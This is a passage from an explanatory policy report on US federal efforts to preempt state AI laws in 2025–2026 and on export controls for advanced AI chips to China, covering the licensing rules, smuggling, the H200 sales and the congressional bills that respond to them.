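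On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, partly on the ground that those laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. Politico's Brendan Bordelon and Christine Mui had obtained a draft three weeks before the signing. According to Fortune (2026), the White House said it would not go after laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

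As the Institute for Law & AI explains, Congress can preempt state laws by statute, but a president generally can't do so alone, and the executive order did not claim to. It relied on lawsuits and money instead.

The order again used BEAD money, targeting "non-deployment" funds, which are what remains of a state's grant after it has paid to build networks, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. Five months after the Senate voted to remove a broadband condition, the administration was trying to create one without Congress. NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, said the condition would apply to laws that directly affect AI's development, not to those that affect AI only incidentally. House Democrats called any such withholding "blatantly unlawful", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth: NTIA Wants ‘Outcome-Driven’ Non-Deployment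 Spending*. They argued that the executive branch can't hold back money that Congress has already appropriated for other reasons. Their objection is strong because Congress had considered almost the same condition and removed it.

The administration was slow to carry out the order. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that agencies missed three deadlines on March 11, 2026, including those for the list of onerous laws and the broadband rule. States went ahead without knowing what the penalties would be. By June they were increasingly regulating AI, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

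### The bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, which the order could not do. Its framework called for preempting state laws on the liability of AI developers and opposed a new federal regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, supported some preemption but told Raw Story that there was little agreement on how much (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026).

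The most detailed attempt came on June 4 from Obernolte and, more surprisingly, Trahan. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would stop states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it also contained federal requirements for the most powerful AI labs, which addressed the complaint that Congress would replace state laws with nothing. Still, one safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws* (2026), written for Politico by Wendler, Bordelon and two more of Hendel's colleagues, described the draft as the Republicans' last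 realistic chance to write federal AI rules before the midterms.

In the Senate, Blackburn, who had brought down the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, negotiated an agreement with the White House that would pair a new moratorium with child safety bills, including the Kids Online Safety Act. NAMIC (2026), an insurers' trade group, told its members that Cruz had said in July that he intended to bring such a bill before his committee if its preemption was narrow. But by August, Cruz's aides were reportedly unsure what he would put forward, according to Gizmodo's *The Future of AI Is in Ted Cruz’s Hands Now*.

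The committee approved Blackburn's rewritten version of the Kids Online Safety Act by voice vote, together with bills on chatbots, young people's privacy and AI toys. But the House and Senate disagreed about what a child safety law should require. Majority Leader John Thune warned that many senators were worried about states' rights, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, saw little room in the calendar, IAPP reported.

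By September lawmakers were paying more attention to AI safety. After several cyber incidents involving AI, Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar began work on a bipartisan safety bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. On September 16 Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance of passing anything before the midterms to be essentially gone.

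### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers and will take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and colleagues (2026) expect state laws to keep differing after the election but think a federal standard is possible. Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the veto threat should push Democrats toward lighter rules that Trump would accept. The threat could just as easily lead to no law, which would suit Democrats who prefer the state laws to anything Trump would sign.

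Trump still wants federal preemption of state AI laws, and Democrats can now ask for more in return. Jung (2026) argued in June, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that only a bipartisan deal could override state laws, and the election has made that harder to dispute. On December 2, a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating preemption at a Washington policy event (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

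The privacy advocate was Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the executive order. The group argues that neither Trump nor a federal agency can wipe out state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). It is right that a president cannot do so alone. An agency can override state law if Congress has given it the power, but Congress has not passed a general AI law that does this, and states can keep enforcing their own laws unless a court stops them.

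## Export controls on AI chips

Hendel's byline is harder to find on stories about AI chips than on those about the FCC or the state AI moratorium. None of his confirmed, freely available articles is about chip exports, so they contain no scoop or forecast on the subject to compare with later events. He may have written more about it for Politico Pro, which keeps much of his daily reporting for subscribers. His colleagues also cover the subject. Memeorandum (2026), a site that lists the day's headlines, credits Jasper Goodman with Politico's story on the December 3, 2026 Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

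Chip controls still overlap with the rest of Hendel's beat because lawmakers who want stricter controls have turned to the annual defense bill, as opponents of state AI laws did.

### How a control works

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, mostly regulates chips by performance instead of by name. A company needs a license to send a chip above a certain limit to a listed country. The main measure is "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, which is above the limit of 4,800.

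Besides computing power, the first public version of the rule, in October 2022, had a condition on links between chips. It covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, because companies train large AI models on thousands of linked chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the links without changing the computing power, and sold the altered chips in China as the A800 and H800. Hetzner (2023) reported in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* that the Biden administration closed that gap a year later. The new rule dropped the condition on links and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area.

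Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only 2,368. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that opposes broad controls, calls it comparable to the widely used H100. The comparison is fair for memory, which is slightly faster on the H20, but the H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's computing power. Fast memory matters a great deal for running a finished model and less for training one, so the H20 was more useful than its score suggests.

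To get a license, the exporter tells BIS what it wants to ship, to whom, and for what purpose. BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments and can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant has to overcome an expected refusal, while a case-by-case review has no such default. BIS can therefore open a market by changing the review policy, without changing the performance limit.

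It can also impose a license requirement by writing privately to a company. According to The Wire China (2025), officials did this to Nvidia in August 2022 for the A100 and H100, two months before the public rules. They wanted to act before Chinese companies could acquire the H100.

### Smuggling and rented chips

A smuggler can order chips for a country where the sale is legal and then forward them to China. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced an indictment over a scheme that allegedly used Thailand and Malaysia in this way, according to the House Select Committee on China (2025). Another case, in early 2026, involved employees of the server maker Super Micro Computer. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, puts the number of chips smuggled at tens of thousands a year, though any such figure is an estimate because nobody can count undetected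 shipments.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. One method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a request from a server at a known location. Only that chip can answer, because the answer requires its secret key. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within roughly 1,000 kilometers of the server. A slow answer proves much less, because ordinary network traffic could have delayed it. Even a perfect location check would not reveal who was using the chip.

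Export controls apply mainly to shipments, which is a problem because a Chinese company can use a chip without owning it or bringing it into China. It can rent time on one in a foreign data center and work over the internet.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department proposed a rule aimed at such rentals. It would require licenses to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). PBS News' *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026) reports that the department also hopes to counter smuggling. BIS could use the licenses to set conditions on who rents the computing power, but licensing new shipments would not by itself control the chips already in those countries.

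In *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure*, Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim said the administration had gone a year and a half without updating its regulations and may have let the most advanced American chips reach companies headquartered in China. They argued that the Commerce Department could fix this in a day by issuing clear guidance.

### From the global rule to the H200

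The Biden administration had tried to deal with both leaks in January 2025 with a licensing rule for almost the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers and capped the number of advanced chips that about 120 of them, including Israel, India and Singapore, could receive. Nvidia objected strongly. Fortune (2025) suggested that Trump might like the rule because he could use licenses to bargain in trade talks.

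Trump's Commerce Department withdrew Biden's rule in May, days before companies had to comply, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, promised a replacement, according to an Associated Press story carried by News-Press NOW (2025). The November 2026 proposal would bring back license requirements for five of the countries that Biden's rule had capped.

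Fortune was right about the bargaining, but it took place with China. In April 2025 the administration required licenses for the H20, which stopped its sale in China, but it reversed itself in July. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called the H20 "a heavily deprecated chip" and said the change was "part of the overall trade negotiation", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, had strongly supported the April restriction and said he would ask Commerce for an explanation.

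The Congressional Research Service points out that such a trade could contradict the past US practice of refusing China's attempts to negotiate over export controls. If the United States is willing to bargain over its controls, it will have a harder time persuading allies to give up their own sales to China for the sake of security.

In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 there if the government received 25 percent, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

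This was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a separate statute forbids BIS from charging for export licenses. The administration used a tariff instead. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a January proclamation that puts a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips when they enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere. Nvidia's chips are made mostly in Taiwan, and those bound for China have to pass through the United States for testing, so the government can collect its share when they enter. A court might still treat a duty on goods that are only passing through as an export tax.

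BIS issued the matching license rule on January 13, 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the sales must also meet security requirements. Exporters must show, among other things, that they are not reducing supply for American customers.

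By mid-March BIS had issued Nvidia its first H200 license for China. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026) reported that Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, read the license and said it showed the risks of such sales, but that disclosure rules kept them from explaining why. Outsiders therefore have little way to judge how strictly BIS applies its conditions.

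### The dispute over selling to China

Supporters of controls argue that China's AI companies lack computing power most of all, and that China's military will benefit from any they get. A group including former officials wrote to the Commerce Department in July 2025 that even the H20 was "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025). The H200 is a much larger concession. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) briefing said it was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that China did not plan to make one as good for two years. The official measure gives a similar ratio, with scores of 15,832 for the H200 and 2,368 for the H20.

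Opponents reply that bans shut American companies out of a huge market and leave it to Chinese ones, which can spend the revenue on better chips. ITIF made this case against Biden's global rule, warning that it would isolate American firms and let Chinese competitors into other countries' markets too. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* reports that some White House officials concluded the restrictions had more or less failed. DeepSeek and Alibaba had built excellent models anyway, and Huawei's chips were improving quickly.

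The Chinese models are weaker evidence against export controls than they seem. They show that the controls did not stop China, but supporters mostly claim that the controls slowed it down. Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. DeepSeek also trained its best-known early models on the H800, which was legal to export to China until October 2023.

China's behavior complicates the case for selling it chips. Its government blocked imports of the H20 after Washington allowed them, and Semafor reports that the H200 offer was partly meant to satisfy Beijing with a better chip. Beijing was willing to turn away American chips to help its own manufacturers, so it will probably keep supporting them whatever Washington decides. Sales could still take some of Huawei's customers, but they are unlikely to keep China dependent on Nvidia for long. In the meantime, they would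 give Chinese developers more computing power, which is the main worry of supporters of export controls.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, says the US government has never settled what the controls should achieve or how to measure their success. A policy meant to keep China two years behind would require different limits from one meant to keep it buying American products.

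### Congress and the defense bill

In response to the H200 decision, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bipartisan bill, the AI Overwatch Act, on January 21, 2026. The bill would let lawmakers review chip exports much as they review arms sales. It would also ban selling China Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

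Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in April. *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), from his office, lists cosponsors ranging from Warren to Cotton. The bill would require the Commerce Department to make certain certifications and give Congress 30 days' notice before approving exports of advanced chips to China. FDD Action, a group that favors a hard line on China, endorsed the bill in *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which says it would also speed up exports by trusted American companies to allies.

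The ban is probably the stronger part of the bill. Congress has never blocked an arms sale through the review process the bill is modeled on, because the president can veto a resolution of disapproval. Notifying Congress would at least let lawmakers see more of the licensing.

After the Super Micro indictments, Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to start carrying out some of the anti-smuggling measures in Cotton's Chip Security Act without waiting for the bill to pass (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026).

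In July both bills were due to go into the Senate's version of the NDAA, along with the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, called this a big win for China hawks. The Blackwell ban had been shortened to 18 months.

Measures in the Senate's text can still be dropped from the final bill. In October 2025 the Senate passed its defense bill 77–20 with another Banks measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers first, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Two months later negotiators left it out of the final bill, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described as a major victory for Nvidia. The January 2026 license rule later adopted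 a milder form of the same idea through its condition on American supply.

The White House was more involved in 2026. In late October, its officials gave congressional staff feedback on export controls being considered for the annual legislation, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*. Reports then emerged that Huang had a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese asset, but the reports made it harder for the administration to put off new limits. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported on November 11 that Trump had approved action three times and Lutnick had held it up. Its sources were anonymous and may have wanted to shift the blame to Lutnick. Commerce proposed its rule on overseas data centers five days later.

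By the end of the month, the affair had started a wider debate over whether Washington was doing enough to keep advanced chips from China, according to PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026). At the December 3 hearing, Huang testified that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips. His testimony weakens one of the easier objections to the Chip Security Act, that it addresses a problem nobody has shown to exist.

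The proposed rule could give congressional leaders a reason to leave chip limits out of the defense bill (NDAA), since Commerce is already acting. But Commerce can withdraw its own rules, as it did in May 2025, and a president can give them up in negotiations with Beijing. Repealing a ban written into the NDAA would take another act of Congress.
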